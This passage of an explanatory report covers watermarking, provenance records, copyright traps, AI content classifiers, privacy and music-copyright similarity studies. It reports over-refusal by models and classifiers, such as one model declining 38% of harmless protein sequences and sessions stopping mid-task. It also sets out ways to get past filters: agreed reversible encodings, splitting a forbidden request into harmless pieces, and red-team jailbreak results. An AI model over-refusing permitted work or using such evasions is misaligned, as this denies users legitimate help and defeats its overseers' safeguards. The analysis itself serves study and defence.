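Google tested the watermark on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and adopted it after users' feedback showed no loss of quality. But *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) reports that Google's detection tools gave outsiders only a yes-or-no result, with no confidence value. A teacher who got a "yes" couldn't tell whether an essay had barely crossed the detection threshold or far exceeded it.

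### Marking the meaning of a sentence

Replacing words damages both kinds of watermark, because each new word also changes the random numbers for the next few positions. Sentence-level watermarks attach the signal to meaning instead. In *AliMark* (2026), Li, Qu and colleagues start with a long secret string of bits and divide it into blocks, one for each sentence. The program then writes a text as follows:

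1. The model proposes several versions of the next sentence.
2. Another network converts each version into an embedding based on its meaning.
3. The program compares the embedding with a few secret directions. It records a 0 for a direction if the embedding points away from it and a 1 otherwise.
4. It keeps a version whose bits match the next block of the secret string, or the nearest match if there is none.

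With two bits per sentence, about one version in four matches by luck, so eight versions give roughly a 90% chance of finding a match.

If the ferryman sentence carried such a mark, the boatman paraphrase should have much the same bits because its meaning is similar. But it also splits the sentence in two. In earlier sentence-level schemes, the signal in each sentence depended on the sentence before it, so one split could also disrupt the signal in neighboring sentences. AliMark's detector tries joining each pair of neighboring sentences and cutting each sentence in half. It then aligns the resulting bits with the secret string, allowing gaps, much as Yuan and colleagues aligned melodies.

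The search makes the false positive rate harder to calculate. A text of 20 sentences produces 40 versions: the original, 19 with two adjacent sentences joined and 20 with a sentence cut. The detector compares each version with several lengths of the secret string and keeps the highest score. This creates the same selection effect as GEMA's 176 attempts. The operator should therefore run the whole search on unmarked texts and set the threshold from the results.

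### Watermarks in audio

Most audio watermarking programs take a finished recording and add a pattern too faint to hear, which a matching detector can recover. *MusicMark* (Yun, Yun and colleagues, 2026) points out that some modern compression software can drop the pattern because it rebuilds music from a summary of its content, and that anyone who runs a music generator can skip the step that adds the pattern.

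MusicMark therefore adds the signal during generation. Its generator starts with random noise and removes it in steps until it has a compressed description of a song, which a decoder turns into sound. An added module adjusts those steps to encode a message, a string of bits that could identify the service. Yun and colleagues left the original generator unchanged and trained the module together with a detector. They trained the pair to keep the message readable after changes such as filtering, a new speed or MP3 compression, and to keep the song close to what the generator would have made without a message.

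The detector reports whether a mark is present and what message it carries, so a successful reading is evidence that a particular service generated the recording. But the detector is a trained network, so its false positive rate can't be calculated from a formula. A 16-bit message would match by accident once in 65,536 times only if the bits that the detector reads from unmarked music were as random as coin flips, which has to be checked on a large collection of unmarked songs.

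### Fingerprints and signed records

A fingerprint adds nothing to the content, so it also works for recordings that nobody marked in advance. The phone app Shazam uses fingerprints to name songs playing nearby, and YouTube's Content ID uses them to check uploads against files from rights holders. In one common method, a program charts the frequencies in a recording over time, keeps the strongest peaks, and stores pairs of peaks with the time between them. To identify a clip, it looks up the clip's pairs and checks that the matches have the same order and spacing in both recordings. Background noise hides some peaks but usually leaves enough to identify the clip.

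A match shows that a clip contains the same recording as a file in the database, but not who owns the recording or whether the user had permission. A band that replays the song produces different peaks, so this kind of fingerprint identifies recordings and not compositions. For text, a company can log everything its model writes and search the log, but Dathathri and colleagues warn that storing every conversation raises privacy concerns.

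A provenance record is a signed statement attached to a file. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content it covers. The camera or program then combines the hash with statements about when, how and with what tool someone made the file, and signs the result with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

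A valid signature on a provenance record proves that the holder of the key made the record's statements about the content, but not that the statements are true. A missing record proves nothing, because a screenshot of the content doesn't include its record. A C2PA record can list the files an editor started from, which would identify the source of an altered photograph. But it lists only what the software recorded, and a generator has no list of the training examples that influenced an output.

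### What the EU asks of AI providers

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its outputs in a form that machines can detect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts and published on June 10, sets out a voluntary way to comply. About 190 organizations had signed it by the end of July, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Providers had until December 2, 2026 to mark outputs from systems that were on the market before August 2, according to the law firm Freshfields in *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

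The code generally asks for two layers of marking, because no single technique yet meets all the legal requirements. Its main measures for providers are:

- **Metadata.** If the file format allows it, providers record whether AI generated or altered the content, and they sign and time-stamp the record. The code doesn't name a standard, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, says that only C2PA meets the criteria.
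- **Watermarks.** Providers embed an imperceptible watermark as well. Plain text can't carry metadata, so a watermark is enough there, and text under 200 tokens (about 150 words) is exempt.
- **Fingerprints and logs.** These are optional, and a provider can't rely on them alone.
- **Detection.** Providers offer a detector, generally free of charge. They may restrict the one for plain-text watermarks to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, because it is less reliable. By February 2, 2027, they must also make it easier to find the right detector for a watermark, for example through a public signpost in the content.
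- **Robustness.** Marking and detection should keep working after ordinary changes, including paraphrasing, repeated translation, changes of pitch or speed, and playing a recording aloud and recording it again. Providers also test them against deliberate attempts to remove or copy a mark.

The robustness measure applies only "to the extent technically feasible", and tests have shown that rewriting can remove many marks. Providers must also measure their detectors' error rates on varied content, including content that their own systems didn't make. But the code specifies only "low error rates", with no maximum, so two companies could both comply even if their false positive rates were very different.

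Under one measure in the code, which protects marks on source material, providers should make their best efforts to keep a file's existing metadata when a system turns the file into something new. The code has no measure for tracing an output back to the training data.

### A mark identifies the tool

A song from Suno could carry every mark in the code and still have the melody of "Atemlos durch die Nacht". The watermark would show that Suno generated the track, which nobody in the Munich case disputed. The objection is right about output watermarks, because they are the same whether the model copied a source or wrote something new.

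A watermark can still help an investigation. Suppose the secret in the ferryman letter appears in a long anonymous post. A watermark could show which company's chatbot wrote the post, so the letter's owner would know whose training records to ask for. The nine-word version would be far too short to carry a watermark.

Even this evidence can mislead, because a watermark that survives small edits also survives dishonest ones. Someone could take a chatbot's harmless answer, insert a private address, and accuse the developer of a leak. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by putting two signals in the same text. The robust signal uses random numbers that depend only on the token just before, so changing a word does little damage. The fragile signal uses random numbers that depend on all the preceding text,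 so changing one word ruins the signal from there on. If a detector finds both signals, the text is intact. If it finds only the robust one, somebody has edited the text. In the paper's tests, the pair outperformed every single watermark at detecting tampering by more than 66 percentage points.

### Copyright traps

To learn whether a model used a particular source, the owner has to mark the source itself. Mapmakers have long invented streets, and dictionary editors have invented words, to expose anyone who copied their work. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) tried the same idea on training data in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*. They inserted a unique passage, or trap, at random places in each of 7,500 public-domain books. The language model Llama 2 generated most of the passages. The books then went into the training data of CroissantLLM, a small model with 1.3 billion parameters.

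CroissantLLM remembered little of ordinary books. On books without traps, two existing membership tests scored 0.51 and 0.52, where 0.5 is guessing. For the traps, Meeus and colleagues measured how well CroissantLLM predicted each passage compared with Llama 2. They then checked whether the planted passages stood out from others that they had generated in the same way but never planted. The scores for the generated traps were:

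| Length of trap | 10 copies | 100 copies | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

Only long traps repeated many times worked at all well. A thousand copies of a 100-token trap total 100,000 tokens, about as much as the average book in the collection. Novelists would not accept that much added text, but a website could hide it from readers, and in a test, a web crawler did collect a trap from an invisible part of a page. Traps with more surprising wording were also easier to detect. Among the longest and most repeated traps, the score rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable text to about 0.8 for the least.

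A score of 0.748 is too low to settle a dispute over one book, but an owner could run a test with a known false positive rate. The owner would generate 100 passages in the same way, choose one at random to publish, and keep the other 99 private. If a model never saw the published passage, that passage has a 1% chance of ranking first among the 100.

Developers often delete repeated passages from training data, which can remove a trap by accident. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) explores "fuzzy" traps, whose copies differ slightly so that they survive this cleaning. The paper includes the caveat that a developer who deliberately looked for traps might still find and remove them.

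### Watermarks that carry over into a new model

When someone trains a model on a chatbot's watermarked output, that output becomes marked source material, and the watermark can leave a detectable trace in the new model. Researchers call this property radioactivity. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) had a Llama 2 chatbot write 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers with a green-list watermark and 100,000 without one. They then fine-tuned an older Llama model separately on mixtures containing different proportions of the two sets.

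Checking the new model's ordinary writing for green tokens didn't work well. Which tokens are green depends on the words before them, so the model had learned to favor green tokens only after word sequences it saw in training. Sander and colleagues therefore fed it watermarked text and checked whether its top prediction at each position was green. They counted each combination of words once and skipped any that had already appeared in the text, since the model could have copied those.

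When 5% of the fine-tuning text carried the watermark, the test found evidence so strong that a model not trained on watermarked text would match it less than once in 100,000 tests. The owner didn't need to know which outputs the other developer had used. With the same 5% share, the test still gave strong results when only one in a thousand of the owner's saved outputs had been in the training set.

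*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect when a small model learned from a larger one's worked solutions to math problems. All three watermarks tested, including SynthID, left clear traces in the smaller model. Its math scores improved about as much as they did with unmarked solutions, so a developer who copied the solutions would have no obvious sign of the watermark.

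Authors could in principle mark their own writing by having a watermarking model reword it before publication. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) examines this approach. The publisher of a technical manual might accept rewording more readily than a novelist would. The amount of text is a bigger obstacle. The 5% in the Llama experiment was about 700,000 tokens, or several novels, in a fine-tuning set of 14 million tokens. One novel among the trillions of tokens in a large model's main training data would probably leave a much weaker trace.

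### Invented facts

Copyright traps and radioactive watermarks are evidence of access to the marked text, but they don't show that a particular output came from it. An invented street can show that a particular map was copied, because the street remains even if the copier redraws the map in another style and translates the names.

The writer of the ferryman letter could try something similar by sending each relative a version with one detail changed. A change to the key's metal would be lost, because the nine-word note leaves that detail out. A change to the plank would survive in the note, but it would send relatives who need the key to the wrong place. Shortening a text tends to leave only the details that are unsafe to falsify.

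An invented entry avoids this problem. The owner of an address file could add a person who doesn't exist, at a randomly chosen address, and no honest user would need to look her up. If a model gives out that address, in any wording or language, the address almost certainly came from the file. But this shows the origin of only the invented entry. If the model also gives out a real neighbor's address, it could have learned that one somewhere else.

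## Judging what an output reveals, whatever its origin

When a model reveals a real neighbor's address, she loses her privacy no matter which file the model learned it from. A disclosed diagnosis or a dangerous procedure also does the same harm whether the model memorized it or worked it out. Some people conclude that a safeguard for private and hazardous material should look only at what an output tells its reader, not at how the model produced it.

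Searching for copies also becomes less useful as models improve. A filter could recognize every dangerous document ever written, in any paraphrase, and still let through a new method. A model could now plausibly produce one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company's Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found a related weakness in software that compares DNA orders with known hazards. They helped develop updates that greatly improved detection of altered sequences.

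### From a written policy to a refusal

A content classifier is a program that estimates how likely a text is to break a written policy. Anthropic calls its policy a constitution. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, one rule is that Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, which the chemical weapons treaty restricts most tightly. A language model uses these rules to write examples of allowed and forbidden exchanges, and the classifier is trained on the labeled examples.

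The harmless examples matter as much as the harmful ones. The open classifier *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) pairs each harmful category with harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones. For the ferryman's family, a developer might pair "Where does my neighbor hide his spare key?" with "Where do people usually hide spare keys?" Without such pairs, a classifier could learn to treat any mention of a key as dangerous.

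The classifier produces a score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which the system refuses. *Conf-Guard* (2026) measured what different thresholds cost. It tested Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and compared it with a new method that builds on the same classifier's scores. When both read users' prompts but not the model's answers, the results were:

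| Harmless requests refused | Attacks missed by Llama Guard 3 | Attacks missed by Conf-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 89% |
| 5% | 80% | 75% |
| 10% | 74% | 67% |
| 15% | 65% | 63% |

Even an operator willing to refuse 15% of harmless requests would have missed nearly two thirds of these attacks. The margins of error reach about ten percentage points, so the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. The drop from the top row to the bottom row is much larger.

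Classifiers do better when they evaluate the answer together with the question. For example, "Under the third one" reveals nothing unless the reader knows the question was which plank hides the key. Anthropic's earlier system used one classifier for questions and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaces them with a single exchange classifier that checks the answer against the question while the model is still writing.

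### What Anthropic's system costs and misses

The exchange classifier used 50% more computing than the pair it replaced, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. Their final system works in two stages:

1. A linear probe watches every exchange. It calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the model has already produced internally while writing, so it costs almost nothing to run.
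2. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier, which the team trained from a small Claude model, reads the exchange as well. The system then combines the two scores and refuses if the result is above the threshold:

> final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe has to judge unfinished answers, and one false alarm could cut off the rest of an answer. The team trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens so that a single odd word would matter less.

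For a month, the team ran this system on real Claude traffic in shadow mode, alongside the live service. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, describes a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where small, fast classifiers select what a slower reasoning model should assess.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to try to break four versions of the system. They counted a failure as high-risk when a single method got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous test questions.

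| System | Computing cost | High-risk failures | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in sequence | 28% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

In total, the final system adds about 1% to the computing needed to run a large Claude model, whereas Anthropic's original 2025 version added 23.7%.

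The improvement in robustness is less certain. At the first system's failure rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 failures on average, and one or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. The three later systems together provide stronger evidence, since they had 8 failures and would have had nearly 19 at the first system's rate. However, the test questions and rewards changed between rounds.

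Anthropic also announced an 87% drop in refusals of harmless requests, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But the first figure is a rise in refusals in an earlier evaluation, while the second is the share of requests that the new system flagged, including any it was right to flag. Compared with the 0.073% in the table, 0.05% is a drop of about a third. Under the new system, wrong refusals affected at most one request in 2,000. Nobody knows what share of the harmful requests in that month's traffic the system missed, because the total number of harmful requests is unknown.

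A filter also protects only the traffic it runs on. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that for eleven months the company's bioweapon classifiers did not cover contractors' exchanges with its models.

### Who gets refused by mistake

An average of one request in 2,000 is a poor guide to a chemist's experience, because most people never ask about chemistry. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless chemistry questions from a general knowledge test and 26% of those from a graduate-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so the mistakes were partly due to the classifier's limited ability in chemistry.

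Newer models show a similar pattern in biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 83% of toxin sequences but also with 38% of harmless protein sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at telling them apart, refusing 76% of the toxins and 7% of the harmless proteins. The paper warns that a refusal doesn't prove that a model recognized the hazard, since the model may avoid the whole subject.

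When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, the system sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model. The company calls this a safety margin, meaning that it deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. At launch, Anthropic said Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. Outside testers asked harder questions than most users do, and *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the model refused 9% of those on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, quotes a user's joke about the model refusing basic biology questions and describes sessions that stopped mid-task.

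In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology policy to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Blocked biology requests fell by about 85% in its tests. Raising the threshold could also cause such a drop, so the missed cases matter as much as the refusals. Anthropic says it checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests and professional research with possible harmful uses.

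Better training won't make a classifier right in every case, because the same text can serve harmful or legitimate purposes. For example, isolating toxins from snake venom could serve a harmful purpose, but scientists did it to develop the blood pressure drug captopril. Anthropic says that legitimate high-risk cybersecurity work differs from harmful work in who is doing it and with what authorization. A classifier that sees only text can't verify either.

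### Contextual integrity

Private information depends on context even more. Contextual integrity, a theory that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information and not as secrecy. A flow is appropriate if it follows the norms of its setting. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) lists five things that those norms cover. When a doctor refers a patient to a specialist, they are:

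- **Subject:** the patient
- **Sender:** the doctor
- **Recipient:** the specialist
- **Type of information:** the diagnosis
- **Transmission principle:** in confidence, for treatment

If the doctor sends the same letter to the patient's employer, the change of recipient alone makes it a serious breach. The recipient matters for the ferryman's letter too, because his sister needs to know where the key is and a stranger doesn't. A filter therefore needs information about who will receive an output to judge what it reveals.

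Language models often fail to act on these norms even when they seem to know them. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found that researchers could tell almost perfectly from models' internal states whether sharing something would break a privacy norm, yet the same models leaked private information in up to 42.5% of test scenarios. *IDP-Bench* (2026) cites a 2024 study that found a similar gap. Leading models behaved differently when carrying out tasks than when answering direct questions, and leaked in over 25% of interactions. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) had language models play people in conversation, one holding private information and the other seeking it. The holders shared the information with people who were entitled to it and needed it, but also with people who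 weren't entitled to it.

These results favor a separate check over relying on the model that writes the answer. The check still needs norms, which are hard to write down. *Say Something Else* (2026) notes that people often disagree about what violates privacy. Researchers can use the law as a standard, and *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes tests that take their correct answers from court decisions or HIPAA, the US health privacy law. It also notes that models' judgments of privacy norms shift with small variations. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) objects that laws don't always match the norms people live by.

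Weapons are easier to cover with a written policy than privacy is, because almost everyone agrees on what the worst outcomes are. A privacy filter can still catch clear cases, such as a stranger asking for a named person's diagnosis. It will be least reliable where people disagree about what it should block. A single error rate would mean little for those cases, because the people who label the test cases would disagree too.

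### Why removing names isn't enough

A simpler filter that only deleted names would often leave in details that identify the person. For example, if a village has one ferry, everyone there knows who "the ferryman" is.

Ordinary details can do the same in combination. In a town of 20,000 people with ages spread evenly up to 80, there are about 29,200 possible dates of birth, or 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. On average, about 0.34 other residents share a given person's combination, so the chance that nobody else does is about 71%. A medical record that omits the name but keeps the town, birth date and sex would therefore usually describe one person, and anyone with a list of residents' birthdays could put the name back.

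Replacing the birth date with a year of birth leaves about 125 people of the same sex. If the record also mentions a job that one adult in 200 has, the expected number of matches falls below one again, assuming job and age are unrelated. A filter that checks one detail at a time would pass them all, because each looks harmless alone.

Information can also leak when an output contains no name for a filter to delete. A list of prescriptions, for example, may reveal a diagnosis that it never mentions. To catch this, a filter has to account for what a particular reader could work out, including with the help of facts that aren't in the output.

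### Can any filter decide what a text means?

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that no filter, however well trained, can reliably judge what every output reveals. They start with computer code. A rule against harmful software concerns what a program does, and by Rice's theorem (1953), no general procedure can decide such questions for every program. They accept that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but predicting what an unfamiliar program will do is also hard in practice.

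Their second argument covers any text of limited length and rests on three assumptions:

1. The model can rewrite its answer according to any reversible rule that a user describes.
2. The reader may know how to reverse the rule, and the filter can't tell which rule is in use, if any.
3. If the reader can turn a text back into a forbidden one, the text is forbidden as well.

Suppose two people have agreed that "It may rain on Thursday" means "The key is under the third plank". By the third assumption, a filter should block that sentence when one of them is the reader. But the filter has only the text to go on, and two people could give any harmless sentence the same meaning. The proof pairs permitted texts with forbidden ones and treats the pairing as the secret rule. Each permitted text must then also be forbidden, which is a contradiction. The only consistent policies are therefore to allow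 everything or to forbid everything.

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and the third one is reasonable, since contextual integrity also makes the reader part of the judgment. The theorem proves that a filter can't rule out a hidden meaning with certainty, a limit that also applies to a person reading someone else's mail. But it doesn't prove that hidden meanings are common or that filters usually miss them.

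The result also applies only to filters that check the output without the user's request, and Glukhov and colleagues say they didn't consider methods that use a model's internal states. Anthropic's 2026 system uses both the request and internal states. Glukhov and colleagues doubted that anyone could guarantee the reliability of methods based on internal states, and the high-risk failure in Anthropic's tests shows that its system isn't perfect.

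### Harmless pieces that add up

Glukhov and colleagues have another argument that still applies when a filter sees the question. Someone could ask for the sister's street in one conversation, for the position of her pear tree in a second, and for the family's winter habits in a third. None of the answers gives away the key, but together they do. If w is the forbidden text, e₁ to eₙ are permitted pieces, and S is the plan for combining them, then:

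> w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

A filter that judges each conversation separately sees the pieces but never S.

Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is limited because the person asking must know S and which pieces to request. A model that prints the alphabet has supplied every letter of every forbidden text, but a user who can put the letters in the right order already knows the text. The danger therefore depends on how much the user still needs from the model.

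Combining separate details poses a worse problem for private information than for many technical hazards. Gathering facts about one person in one place takes no expertise. Working out how the parts of a complicated procedure fit together may take a skilled person, although a capable model might also supply some of that skill.

### Raising the cost

The usual reply is that a filter only has to make misuse difficult to be useful. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) accepts that making a model fully robust is "probably impossible" and aims instead to make successful attacks slow and difficult. Tests by Cunningham and colleagues give some idea of the effort required. With the older pair of classifiers, testers found four methods that worked on all eight dangerous questions, after an average of 27 hours each. With the exchange classifier, they found one, which took 100 hours. For the third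 system, paid testers found none, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Hours of work deter amateurs more than governments, and Anthropic names state weapons programs among its concerns. Once somebody publishes a working method, everyone else can use it with less work, so developers have to keep repairing their filters. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

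The reply is convincing for hazardous instructions as long as attackers have easier options elsewhere or give up. It is weaker for a secret, such as a person's diagnosis, because one successful attempt is enough to reveal it and the disclosure can't be undone.

Glukhov and colleagues similarly conclude that developers should treat filtering as a security problem, control who has access, and monitor what users do. Monitoring can connect requests that look harmless separately. Anthropic says it uses access controls and later analysis of traffic alongside its classifiers. It also offers verified life scientists less restrictive safeguards. Checking who someone is provides context that a classifier can't find in the text, but it requires the developer to collect more information about its users.

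### Whose data leaked, and from which document

When a filter blocks an address, the developer doesn't learn whose records leaked or which document to remove from the training data. This is a serious objection, because the developer may need both facts to warn the person or honor a deletion request. The address also stays in the model's weights, so anyone who runs the model without the filter might still extract it.

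Even telling whether an address is private can require knowledge of the person. A fictional detective's address looks like a real one, and a model may invent a diagnosis for a real patient that happens to be right. The developer could compare suspicious outputs with true records, but it would then have to store the private information it was trying to protect.

A flagged output can at least start an investigation. The developer can search its training data for the name and address together, in any wording or language. If only one document contains both, it is the most likely source, although confirming this would require a control model trained without it. If fifty documents contain the address, removing one will probably change little. If no document contains both, the model may have combined facts from several places or guessed. There is then no single document to delete, but the developer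 still has to stop the model from giving out the address.

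## How reliable are experts, listeners and algorithms on disputed songs?

Comparing distinctive parts and judging by overall impression both depend on some person or program being able to tell a copied song from one written independently. Researchers have tested listeners and algorithms on this, mostly by checking how often their judgments match court rulings, but have hardly tested forensic musicologists.

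### Forty court cases and 51 listeners

Yuan and colleagues, who scored melodies by their percentage of identical notes, also asked people to judge the same 40 cases. These were all the cases in an online archive in which substantial similarity was the deciding issue, the outcome was final, and complete recordings of both songs were available. The cases date from 1915 to 2018, and 30 are American. The outcome was infringement in 18 cases and no infringement in 22.

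The study used three versions of the disputed passages, which lasted 25 seconds on average: the original recording, the melody alone on a computer piano with both songs in the same key and at the same tempo, and the lyrics as text for the 34 cases that had any. Twenty-eight people heard the recordings, and 23 others judged the melodies and lyrics separately. Everyone read a jury instruction on substantial similarity, rated each pair from 1 to 5, and said whether the second song infringed the first.

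On average, people agreed with the court 57.9% of the time when they heard the recordings, 57.5% when they heard only the melodies, and 51.5% when they read the lyrics. Someone who answered "no infringement" every time would have agreed with it 55% of the time.

Agreement varied much more from case to case than from person to person. Participants with musical experience did about as well as the others, but there were only 11 of them. Nearly all the participants were native Chinese speakers who reported knowing English. Most of the songs were in English, so the result for lyrics may not apply to an American jury.

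### How 57.9% and 83% can both be true

Yuan and colleagues also report an accuracy of 83% for people who heard the recordings. The 57.9% figure is based on each person's yes-or-no answers. For the 83% figure, the team averaged the similarity ratings for each case and chose the cutoff that best separated the infringing cases from the rest.

Suppose a group judges four pairs of songs:

| Pair | Court's decision | Listeners who say it infringes |
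|---|---|---|
| A | Infringement | 45% |
| B | Infringement | 40% |
| C | No infringement | 20% |
| D | No infringement | 10% |

Listeners' individual answers agree with the court 45%, 40%, 80% and 90% of the time on the four songs, or about 64% on average. A majority vote would clear all four songs and get two wrong. But more listeners found infringement in the two songs the court ruled infringing than in the other two, so a cutoff at 30% would sort all four correctly.

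The real participants behaved similarly. They were reluctant to call anything infringement, but they gave higher similarity ratings to the infringing songs. A jury can't use this pattern, because it hears one case and has no other ratings to compare it with. For a single juror with no other evidence, 57.9% is the more realistic figure.

### Cutoffs chosen after the fact

The team chose cutoffs for two algorithms in the same way. With a cutoff of 44.6% identical notes, melodic identity matched the outcome in 30 of the 40 cases, or 75%. It flagged 14 of the 18 infringing songs and cleared 16 of the other 22. Musly, an open-source program that compares the overall sound of recordings, matched the outcome in 27 cases, or 68%.

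These figures overstate accuracy because the team chose each cutoff after seeing the answers. If one infringing song scores 45% and one innocent song 44%, the best cutoff falls between them, but the next pair could easily score the other way round. Yuan and colleagues also tried cutoffs from earlier studies. With those cutoffs, melodic identity matched 27 or 28 cases, depending on the study, and Musly matched 24. The earlier studies had used some of the same cases, so the figures might be lower still on a completely new set.

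A program that scored the 40 cases at random would match about 24 of the outcomes (60%) on average if someone picked the best cutoff afterwards. It would match at least 27 about one time in nine, so Musly's result could easily be luck. It would reach 30 matches less than one time in a hundred, so melodic identity does seem to predict outcomes better than chance.

The same problem affects the higher scores in older studies. The 2009 algorithm by Müllensiefen and Pendzich matched 18 of 20 American decisions. It gives short motives more weight the rarer they are in pop songs. In "Twinkle, Twinkle, Little Star", for example, a repeated note followed by a leap of seven semitones has a weight of 1.57, while a repeated note followed by a step down of two semitones, which is far more common, has a weight of 0.16.

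In one version, the score is the total weight of the shared motives divided by the total weight of all the motives in the plaintiff's melody. If the plaintiff's melody has one rare motive with a weight of 1.57 and five common ones with a weight of 0.16 each, the total is 2.37. A song that shares only the rare motive scores 66%, while a song that shares all five common ones scores 34%.

This is close to what a forensic musicologist tries to do with prior art. Müllensiefen and Cason (2012) report in *Singing from the same sheet* that scoring from the plaintiff's side worked best. But the 2009 study compared several formulas, each with its own best cutoff, on the same 20 cases, and picking the best formula afterwards also inflates the result.

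Savage, Cronin and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Music Copyright Infringement*, applied melodic identity to those 20 cases and matched the court's decision in 16. Courts found no infringement in 11 of the 13 pairs that scored below 50%, and infringement in five of the seven that scored above 50%. They attribute all four misses to circumstances outside the melody. In one, John Fogerty was accused of copying a song he had written himself. These explanations are plausible, but nobody checked whether similar circumstances were present in the 16 cases the method got right.

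| Method | Cases | Matched the outcome | Always answering "no" | Random scores with the best cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rarity-weighted motives, Müllensiefen and Pendzich | 20 | 18 (90%) | 13 (65%) | about 14 (69%) |
| Melodic identity, Savage and colleagues | 20 | 16 (80%) | 13 (65%) | about 14 (69%) |
| Melodic identity, Yuan and colleagues | 40 | 30 (75%) | 22 (55%) | about 24 (60%) |
| Musly, Yuan and colleagues | 40 | 27 (68%) | 22 (55%) | about 24 (60%) |
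| Average ratings of recordings, Yuan and colleagues | 40 | 33 (83%) | 22 (55%) | about 24 (60%) |

The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because always siding with the defendant would have scored 65%. In the last study, listeners beat melodic identity by only three cases, too few to show that people are better than the algorithm. In a follow-up with 19 cases and 37 listeners, Müllensiefen and Cason found that an algorithm agreed with courts about as well as the listeners did.

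### The same melody in another arrangement

People's ratings of full recordings predicted court outcomes best, although Yuan and colleagues had expected people to agree with courts most often when they heard only the melodies, since judges have traditionally treated melody as the main evidence. In *Are computers really better at judging copyright infringement cases than humans?* (2023), McBrearty explains this result by arguing that a melody loses part of its meaning without its chords, because the same note can sound settled over one chord and tense over another.

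A less reassuring explanation is that judges and jurors agree with study participants because recordings mislead both groups into the same mistakes.

An experiment that Jamie Lund published in 2011 suggests that recordings can have this effect. Lund used the songs from *Swirsky v. Carey* and from *Gaste v. Kaiserman*, a case about the ballad "Feelings". According to *Music Copyright Project*, an online description of the experiment, one group heard each pair of songs performed with the same tempo, key, instruments and style. The other group heard the same compositions in contrasting performances. Both groups judged whether the compositions were substantially similar.

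For one pair of songs, 86% of the people who heard matching performances said yes, while 85% of those who heard contrasting performances said no, according to a review on the legal website Jotwell. Both groups heard the same copyright-protected notes, so the arrangement alone reversed the result.

The effect was weaker for "Feelings". *Music Copyright Project* suggests this is because the two songs are nearly identical, so the performance matters less. If so, arrangements sway listeners most in borderline disputes, the kind a court is most likely to hear. Yuan and colleagues point out that Lund tested only two cases and didn't include the original recordings. But a difference of about 70 percentage points is hard to dismiss, even for a single pair.

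A new arrangement can hide a copied tune, which is a serious problem for judging transformed copies by ear. "My Sweet Lord" seems to be an example. Participants who heard the recordings rated its similarity to "He's So Fine" below 2 out of 5, although more than half the notes in the two melodies match and the court found infringement.

### How often musicologists agree

Forensic musicologists train themselves to disregard the arrangement when they compare songs, but no published study appears to measure how often they are wrong about whether one song came from another. The closest evidence concerns whether musically experienced people agree with each other.

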